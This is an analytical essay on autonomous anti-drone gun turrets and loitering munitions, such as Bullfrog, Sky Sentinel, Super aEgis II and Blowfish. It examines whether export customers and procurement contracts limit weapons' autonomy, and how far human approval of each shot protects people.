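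In November 2025, Allen Control Systems announced contracts with the South Korean and UAE armed forces. The company says that its Bullfrog weapon system finds and follows a target, then presents it to an operator who must approve the shot. Mathews (2025) likewise wrote in Fortune that the software aims so that a human can shoot. But Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, called the system fully autonomous with a human "on the loop" rather than in it. Both accounts may be accurate if the customer can choose whether an operator must approve each shot. Futurism reported that in 2024 the company's chief strategy officer, Brice Cooper, told Wired that Bullfrog was "fully autonomous-capable" and that the company was waiting for the government to determine its needs.

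Bullfrog can also follow people. According to TechSpot, the company's footage shows it switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. The company responded that Bullfrog has "robust software protections" against fully autonomous engagement of designated targets, including human combatants, and cannot attack people without human oversight. "Oversight" could mean approving each shot or only watching, with the ability to stop the gun. The company has not explained how the protections work or whether a customer can remove them. Software protections are also weaker than a physical switch in the firing circuit.

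Ukraine's Sky Sentinel is the most autonomous of these gun stations, by its maker's description. The trailer-mounted turret carries a 12.7 mm machine gun. Once soldiers have positioned it and connected it to radar data, it detects and tracks targets, calculates the shot and fires "all on its own", according to Kabachynskyi's *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones* (May 2025). The article adds that one prototype had shot down four Shahed drones.

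These kills are the basis for the widespread claim that Sky Sentinel shot down a drone without human input. The claim is plausible, but Kabachynskyi's article describes the turret's abilities and its combat record separately, and does not say that nobody approved those shots. In June 2025, DroneXL (2025) reported an officer's count of at least six drones shot down and used the more cautious phrase "minimal human involvement". UNITED24 Media, which published Kabachynskyi's article, is linked to the government fundraising platform that was collecting money for the turrets, so it had a reason to present them favourably.

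Donors nevertheless paid for more turrets, giving $3.3 million for 22 by February 2026, or $150,000 each, according to UNITED24's *Sky Sentinel Fundraiser Completed* (2026). In April a US Army paper, *Sky Sentinel* (2026), recommended that the army adopt similar low-cost automated air defences, but noted the turret's short range and vulnerability to bad weather.

Ukraine is an unusually favourable place for automatic fire at aircraft because it closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022. Almost nothing harmless and larger than a bird should approach a city there by air. The UAE has some of the world's busiest airports, so the operators of a gun near one of them could not assume that everything in the sky was hostile.

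### The Korean offers

South Korean companies are also selling weapons against drones. At the Eurosatory arms fair near Paris in June 2026, Hyundai Rotem, which makes South Korea's K2 tank, presented a system built around an unmanned gun turret. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Rotem to Participate in Eurosatory 2026* (2026) describes software that determines a drone's type, distance and altitude, then ranks the threat. The system first tries to jam the drone. If that fails, it can send another drone to collide with the target, fire the turret's gun or use an active protection system. The article does not explain who approves each step.

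Hyundai Rotem's offer aimed most directly at the Gulf uses small drones instead of a gun to stop other drones. It is an anti-drone version of the Sherpa, a six-wheeled unmanned vehicle, and consists of one vehicle with a radar and camera and another with more than ten interceptor drones. BizHanKook's *Hyundai Rotem Unveils Korea's First 'Anti-Drone Unmanned Vehicle'* (2026) reports that the interceptors fly at over 200 km/h and ram their targets, and it cites the company's claim of strong interest from Middle Eastern countries. That speed is only slightly faster than a Shahed's, so an interceptor launched late would struggle to catch one from behind. If an operator can call off the collision after launch, the vehicle could send out an interceptor at once and leave the final decision until later, which is impossible with a bullet. The report does not mention such a control.

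The UAE has also shown interest in CIWS-II, a naval gun that the South Korean company LIG Nex1 is developing as a warship's last defence. BizHanKook's undated article *UAE Shows Unusual Interest in CIWS-II Currently Under Development by LIG Nex1* reports that South Korea's arms procurement agency disclosed this interest. The agency expects to complete development in 2027 and deploy the gun in 2030, so the gun cannot meet the UAE's immediate needs.

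The navy wants CIWS-II to stop missiles flying at twice the speed of sound or more. At that speed, a missile crosses 1.5 km in just over two seconds. Nobody could approve each shot in that time, so the gun will almost certainly need an automatic firing mode. LIG Nex1 also plans a land-based version to protect runways and command posts. A UAE air base could then have a Korean gun that fires automatically at missiles alongside the Super aEgis II, which requires a password before it fires at a person.

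South Korea's reputation as a supplier of air defences has improved during the war. The UAE used the Korean M-SAM II missile in combat for the first time, and Shephard's *UAE's first combat use of M-SAM II could raise export prospects* linked this to a sharp rise in LIG Nex1's share price. South Korea also buys foreign systems. Its armed forces have ordered Bullfrog, and MARSS reports talks about using Damita to meet South Korean needs.

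There is no sign that DoDAAM competes in this market. None of the reports on the Gulf's anti-drone orders mentions the company, and it is not known to have announced a version of the Super aEgis II for shooting down drones. It may still be selling turrets for guarding perimeters without publicizing the sales.

The old turret can turn fast enough to follow a passing drone. A drone 200 metres away flying at 51 metres per second crosses the gunner's view at about 15 degrees per second, and the mount can turn four times as fast. But the published specifications list no radar, and the software is designed to detect people and vehicles. The gun also cannot point more than 60 degrees above the horizontal, so it could not hit a drone diving from almost directly overhead. DoDAAM would need better sensors and new software to compete with Slinger.

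### A separate setting for each kind of target

An air base may need protection against drones and intruders at the same time, and the same gun can often shoot at both. The gun's owner could allow automatic fire at drones while requiring approval to fire at people. Bullfrog's reported protections for people are an example. MARSS also advertises options in *NiDAR Command* that depend on the type of target, but does not explain whether they affect permission to fire.

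In such a system, sensors would measure an object's position and movement. A software classifier would then label it as a drone, bird, person, vehicle or unknown object, and a set of rules would assign a firing mode to each label. A cautious set of rules might allow automatic fire only at drones, forbid fire at birds and require approval for everything else, including anything the classifier was unsure about.

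The rules protect people only if the label is right. The consequences of a mistake vary greatly:

| Actual object | Classifier's label | What the gun does |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | Person or unknown | Waits for approval while the drone flies on |
| Drone | Bird | Holds fire, and the drone gets through |
| Bird | Drone | Fires and wastes ammunition |
| Person | Drone | Fires at the person without approval |
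| Aircraft with people on board | Drone | Fires at the aircraft without approval |

Even a low error rate may be too high. Suppose the cameras at a base pick up 50 people a day, mostly guards and repair crews, and the classifier mistakes one in 10,000 for a drone. With 18,250 sightings a year, the gun would fire at a person about twice a year. Requiring more confidence before the classifier labels something a drone would reduce these mistakes, but more real drones would then have to wait for approval.

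The target's speed and angle can provide a second check. Nobody runs at 25 metres per second, so the gun could be set not to fire automatically at anything slower, whatever its label. Cars can reach that speed, so the owner might also forbid automatic fire below a certain angle above the horizon. That angle would have to be small, because a drone 50 metres above the ground and 1.5 km away is less than two degrees above the horizon. A hovering drone would fail the speed test, so the gun would need an operator's approval to fire at it, even if the drone was about to drop a grenade.

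The two checks must also apply to the same object. If a drone flies past a guard on a watchtower, the radar might measure the drone's speed while the camera locks on to the guard. A bullet aimed correctly at a drone can also miss and hit someone behind it. Slinger's owners can program it not to fire in certain directions, but EOS mentions this feature only for a stationary gun.

Checking a target's speed and height does not protect people in aircraft, which may fly as fast as a Shahed or much faster. To avoid firing on them, the system needs flight plans, identification signals or an operator who knows which aircraft are due. Early in the 2026 war, friendly forces shot down three American F-15 fighters over Kuwait as they returned from a mission. Draper suggested that the forces may not have had the same information about which aircraft were in the air, and did not blame a technical failure.

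Requiring an operator to approve every target would not prevent all such mistakes. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automated air defences, examines the human operator's role in the shootdowns of airliners including Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014. An operator with ten seconds to check a drone label is unlikely to notice that it is wrong unless the screen also shows evidence the classifier did not use, such as the flight plan of an aircraft due to land.

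## Do export customers decide how much autonomy a weapon has?

An air base can require approval for shots at people and allow automatic fire at drones only if a manufacturer sells it a gun with both options. The story of the Super aEgis II suggests that buyers have a large say in what manufacturers offer. Set out as an argument, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. DoDAAM offered a turret that could fire automatically.
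2. Prospective buyers asked for safeguards.
3. DoDAAM added safeguards because of that request.
4. Every user requires a human to approve each shot.
5. Therefore, buyers' demands limit how much autonomy weapons have.

The premise about automatic fire is well supported, since New Atlas, Army Guide, and Boulanin and Verbruggen all describe the feature. The other three premises rely on a single 2015 BBC article. The turret already had a manual mode in 2010, so the customers' request may have changed less than the article implies. The claim about users comes from DoDAAM and probably covers only two foreign customers.

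Even if every premise is true, it does not follow that export customers decide how much autonomy a weapon has. DoDAAM kept automatic fire when it added the safeguards, so buyers restricted only how they used the turret. The company might also have offered something similar without the request, since its smaller gun of 2007 already had a setting in which a control room directed the firing.

The users are also a selected group, because armies that distrusted the turret completely would not have bought it and those that wanted automatic fire might have chosen another weapon. The choices of two customers are therefore weak evidence about either kind of army.

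### Capability, default and use

A market can influence the capability a manufacturer builds into a weapon, the weapon's default setting on delivery, and the setting the army uses.

| | Who decides | How a buyer can influence it | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The manufacturer | By ordering a different design or refusing to buy | New software or parts |
| Default setting | The manufacturer, unless the contract specifies it | By naming a mode in the contract | A change of mode |
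| Setting in use | The army that owns the weapon | The buyer decides directly | A change of mode, perhaps within minutes |

The default setting matters because an army with no strong view may leave it alone, and an officer who changes it takes responsibility for doing so. No known source gives the mode in which DoDAAM delivers the Super aEgis II. If the turret arrives with human approval switched on, the users' reported choice may be partly inertia. If it arrives in automatic mode, every customer has deliberately restricted it, which would be much better evidence of what customers want.

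The DoDAAM story is mostly about which setting is in use. If the company added the intermediate mode because worried buyers asked for it, the turret gained an option, and a gun with more options can suit more armies, including less cautious ones.

The restraint also probably did not come from export customers in particular. The Sentry Tech and the SGR-A1, which Israel and South Korea developed for their own borders, reportedly left firing to an operator. The Super aEgis II is the only one of the three models with both a reported automatic mode and known foreign buyers. Three models are too few to show that exporting leads to more autonomy, and DoDAAM also designed its turret with the Korean border in mind. But the comparison suggests that armies buying from their own industry can be at least as restrictive as foreign customers.

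### Why an army might insist on approval

An army could require approval for several reasons, and how it would behave in other situations depends on the reason. DoDAAM might also have exaggerated its customers' caution, and from that we could predict something about DoDAAM.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The army fears shooting its own staff | It relaxes the requirement after clearing everyone from the area |
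| Commanders want to keep their authority | Soldiers with ordinary guns also need permission to fire |
| The army fears legal liability | It keeps records of approvals and has different rules for peace and war |
| People approach slowly, so approval costs little | The same army accepts automatic fire at missiles and drones |
| The manufacturer wants to reassure the public | It stresses human control to journalists and automation to buyers |

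Fear of shooting one's own side has held back purchases before. The United States pioneered active protection systems for tanks, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found that it had still not formally acquired one by 2017. The American military worried about the systems' very short reaction times, their vulnerability to countermeasures and the danger to civilians and friendly forces. It then began to speed up purchases, probably because anti-tank weapons had spread and Russia had become more active in Eastern Europe. The same fear may explain why Gulf air bases require approval to fire. It would be reasonable, because the people nearest the fence at most bases on an ordinary day are guards and repair crews. If so, a serious ground attack might lead the bases to set that fear aside too.

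The exchange of fire at Cheorwon in May 2020 supports the explanation about authority. The South Korean soldiers waited for their battalion commander's order before trying to shoot back, and an army with that rule for soldiers would naturally apply it to a sentry gun. Boulanin and Verbruggen also write that some military professionals see certain autonomous capabilities as a threat to their professional ethos. Better software would do little to change such attitudes, so the restraint could continue even after the turret's technical weaknesses are fixed.

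There is less evidence that legal liability influenced how much autonomy customers chose. The law does limit automatic fire, especially at a base in peacetime, and Boulanin and Verbruggen count legal obligations among the main obstacles to autonomy in weapons. But none of the reports on the turret connects the autonomy setting used in Qatar or the UAE to legal advice.

The best-supported explanation is that people on foot approach slowly, so spending ten seconds on approval makes almost no difference against them. The same delay can let drones through when several arrive together. The other defensive weapons in the SIPRI survey follow this pattern, as does the UAE's reported interest in a Korean naval gun for use against supersonic missiles. If this explanation is right, a war with many drones increases demand for automatic fire even if attitudes to killing by machine stay the same.

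The explanation about reassurance, unlike the others, casts doubt on whether customers require human approval at all. DoDAAM had an obvious interest in telling the BBC that they did. But its engineers also called human intervention temporary, which a company trying only to calm the public would have avoided saying. Wanting to reassure the public may have led DoDAAM to simplify its account, but it does not explain why the company built a mode that requires approval.

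Several of these reasons may apply at once, and those about staff, authority, law and time are all compatible with buyers demanding safeguards. But they lead to different expectations about the next purchase. A base's standing orders would help show which reasons apply, especially if the orders allowed automatic fire after an evacuation or against certain targets.

### What the seller gains from keeping automatic fire

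Once a company has written the software for automatic fire, removing it saves almost nothing and may lose a customer. Adding a lock can cheaply win over a worried buyer while keeping the product attractive to others. Kongsberg's Naval Strike Missile can look for ships of a chosen type in an area that the operator sets. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, users can reprogram its criteria for attacking to suit different rules of engagement, so this design, too, can serve buyers with different policies.

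Human approval is also easier to provide for some weapons than for others. Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* (2019) points out that human oversight of a drone requires a secure, jam-resistant, long-range link, which a drone that attacks without approval does not need. A turret beside a fence can use a buried cable. Human control therefore adds more expense or unreliability to a drone than to a fixed gun, so drone buyers may not show the same restraint as buyers of fixed guns.

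Some companies say they limit autonomy themselves. Slijper (2019) surveyed the policies of 50 arms manufacturers, including DoDAAM, in *Slippery Slope*, written for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns against autonomous weapons. Slijper rated four companies as best practice, 16 as medium concern and 30 as high concern. The ratings partly measure openness, because Slijper rated a company as high concern if it worked on relevant technology and gave no meaningful answer, whatever its private policy.

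The British company BAE Systems told PAX that it supported its "customers' view that there needs to be human input over the use of force". This is some evidence for the market argument, since a large exporter said its customers wanted human control. The answer is also convenient for BAE, which could change its position if its customers changed theirs.

Another company in the survey had a policy against developing any system that could fire without human intervention, so customers who wanted automatic fire could not buy it from that company. DoDAAM, by contrast, let users of the Super aEgis II choose the mode.

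### What an exporting government could require

The exporting government could also ask a customer to promise to keep human approval switched on. If South Korea had done so for the Super aEgis II, the users' uniform choice would reflect South Korean policy rather than their own preferences. None of the reports on the turret's sales mentions such a condition. Such a promise would be hard to enforce. An inspector can see whether a turret is still at the base that ordered it, but would need access to the control room and its records to learn which mode the operators had used.

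### Drones advertised as fully autonomous

Some manufacturers advertise automatic attack, which suggests that arms buyers do not generally dislike it. On 5 November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes on particular targets (US Department of Defense transcript, *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*).

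Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) reported the speech under a headline about China exporting killer robots to the Middle East, which goes further than Esper did. He mentioned the Middle East in a sentence about the Chinese government's exports of advanced military drones. In the next sentence, he introduced the drones advertised as autonomous with "in addition" and did not name their buyers. Kania's *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), a Brookings Institution paper, also combined the two statements.

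Esper did not vouch for the advertising either. Breaking Defense noted that he stressed the word "advertised", which suggested some doubt about what the drones could do. In another speech, published by US Indo-Pacific Command, he said the manufacturers "claim" their drones can carry out lethal strikes. He also had a reason to emphasise the threat, since he was urging Congress and American companies to invest in military AI.

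Esper named no manufacturer, but Kania thought he probably meant the Chinese company Ziyan, which Defense One gave as an example. Ziyan makes the Blowfish, a small helicopter drone that can carry a machine gun. The A3 version weighs 38 kg and can lift 15 kg, according to *MAKS 2019*, Genty-Boudry's (2019) report from the Moscow air show.

Ziyan's claims about autonomy are vague. Defense One quotes the company as saying that the A3 "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including precision strikes. That could mean the drone selects its own targets, or only that it flies by itself to a target a human has chosen. Global Times' *Chinese helicopter drones capable of intelligent swarm attacks* (2019), based on a company statement, describes up to ten armed drones that take off at the push of a button and form a swarm. A drone can take off and keep formation without deciding whom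 to attack. Kania warns that nobody can judge a weapon's level of autonomy from its appearance alone.

The evidence that Gulf states bought the Blowfish is better, although it too comes mostly from the seller. In *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft*, a report for AFP, Ehret (2018) wrote that in November 2018 Ziyan already had Abu Dhabi as a customer and was in talks with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. Wu Xiaozhen, who managed the company's overseas projects, told Ehret that Ziyan could install "whatever the customer wants", referring to the choice of gun, not the firing mode. Genty-Boudry reported that, in 2019, a spokesperson said the military A3 should be starting its deployment with Emirati forces.

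The relationship seems to have lasted. Hannam (2026), in *ZIYAN Secures 10-Year Strategic Partnership for Middle East Operations*, reports that Ziyan appointed AxisNova Technology, a UAE company, to provide technical support, after-sales service and operational management for the Blowfish across the region for ten years. Ziyan says that working closely with local users helps it refine its products, so Gulf customers could influence later versions. The announcement does not mention who approves an attack.

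The UAE has therefore reportedly bought both a Korean turret that it sets to require human approval and a Chinese drone whose manufacturer, Ziyan, advertises autonomous strikes. It may keep the drone under human control too, or have bought it for reasons other than autonomy. Ehret reports that Chinese drones were competitively priced and that American export restrictions left a gap in the market. Ziyan's advertising did not stop the UAE from buying the drone, even though the country had supposedly insisted on human control of the turret.

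China's government is unlikely to restrain such sales on the grounds of autonomy. It has called for a treaty against fully autonomous lethal weapons, but Kania explains that its 2018 definition of them was extremely narrow. Among other conditions, a weapon qualified only if nobody could stop it once it had started. A drone with an abort button would fall outside that definition even if it chose its own targets.

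The Israeli Harpy is a stronger counterexample than the Blowfish because its autonomy is better established. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that, once launched, circles over an area until it finds a radar installation and then dives into it without further human approval. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Israel has exported the Harpy and similar weapons to many countries. The Harpy can recognize a radar by its signals, whereas a sentry gun detects only a warm, moving shape. Customers who refuse automatic fire at people may therefore accept it against equipment.

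The Kargu, a small loitering munition made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is harder to classify. Slijper quotes STM as saying in 2019 that the drone could "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of target coordinates". A human who enters coordinates has at least chosen the place to attack. But STM was also adding AI features, including facial recognition, and others had described the Kargu as able to find and kill people without human intervention.

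### What a buyer can put in a contract

Customers have the most influence before a manufacturer has settled the design. SIPRI (2026) describes procurement as the phase in which armed forces specify how humans and weapons will interact. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, say that before inviting offers, a buyer should turn its principles into testable requirements that can be written into a contract. Adding them later may be difficult. An army that buys a finished turret can still choose its settings but has less chance of changing the turret's capabilities.

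A general request for "safeguards", like the one DoDAAM reportedly received, leaves most of the decisions to the manufacturer. For a turret at an air base, a buyer could be more specific:

| General request | Requirement that a buyer could test |
|---|---|
| A human must stay in control | The gun fires only if an operator has chosen the target on the screen and then pressed a separate firing control |
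| The gun must be safe if the link fails | The gun locks within one second of losing contact with the control room |
| Nobody may change the mode without permission | A change requires two keys held by different officers and leaves a permanent record |
| Updates must not create new dangers | The supplier repeats the firing tests after every change to the software |

The contract also determines what the supplier must prove and who is responsible if the weapon fails. Goussac and Boulanin argue that a buyer cannot simply accept the supplier's assurances, so it needs its own technical experts or an outside body it trusts. A 2022 US Defense Department plan called for standard contract wording on independent tests, performance monitoring and what happens if a system cannot be used in line with the department's principles. Goussac and Boulanin found it unclear how this would work while the department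 was also trying to buy much faster.

Testing a software safeguard takes many trials. Suppose 1,000 people walk past an unloaded turret, the testers never approve a shot, and the turret never tries to fire. If the trials are independent and realistic, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the failure rate at three divided by the number of trials, so the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the turret would fire without approval in less than 0.3 per cent of such encounters. At a base where the cameras pick up 50 people a day, that could still mean up to 55 unapproved attempts to fire a year. Ruling out more than one a year would take about 55,000 trials without a failure. A buyer could avoid much of this work by requiring a hand-operated switch in the firing circuit.

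Buyers also have a legal reason to ask for details. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to review whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. A contract can require the supplier to provide the documents needed for this review. But Goussac and Boulanin point out that the protocol does not define "new", which is a problem for weapons whose software keeps changing. An army that reviewed a turret in its human-in-the-loop mode might later switch on automatic fire and argue that no further review was necessary.

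Sellers can also influence what buyers want. Armed forces increasingly work with suppliers to decide what they need, and Goussac and Boulanin warn that this can let industry shape military requirements. For example, a customer that wants to watch a fence may decide after a demonstration that it needs a gun that can fire by itself. Their case studies are Ukraine, the United States and Britain, so it is unclear how much of this applies to Gulf purchases. The reported request to DoDAAM would be an example of the more usual pattern, in which buyers influence the seller, but the public record does not show whether the buyers wanted an autonomous gun before DoDAAM offered them one.

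A contract protects the buyer against the supplier, and the buyer can waive its own conditions. If Qatar had required DoDAAM to disable automatic fire, Qatar could later pay the company to enable it again. Only a rule that binds the buyer, such as a national law or a condition of the export licence, would prevent that.
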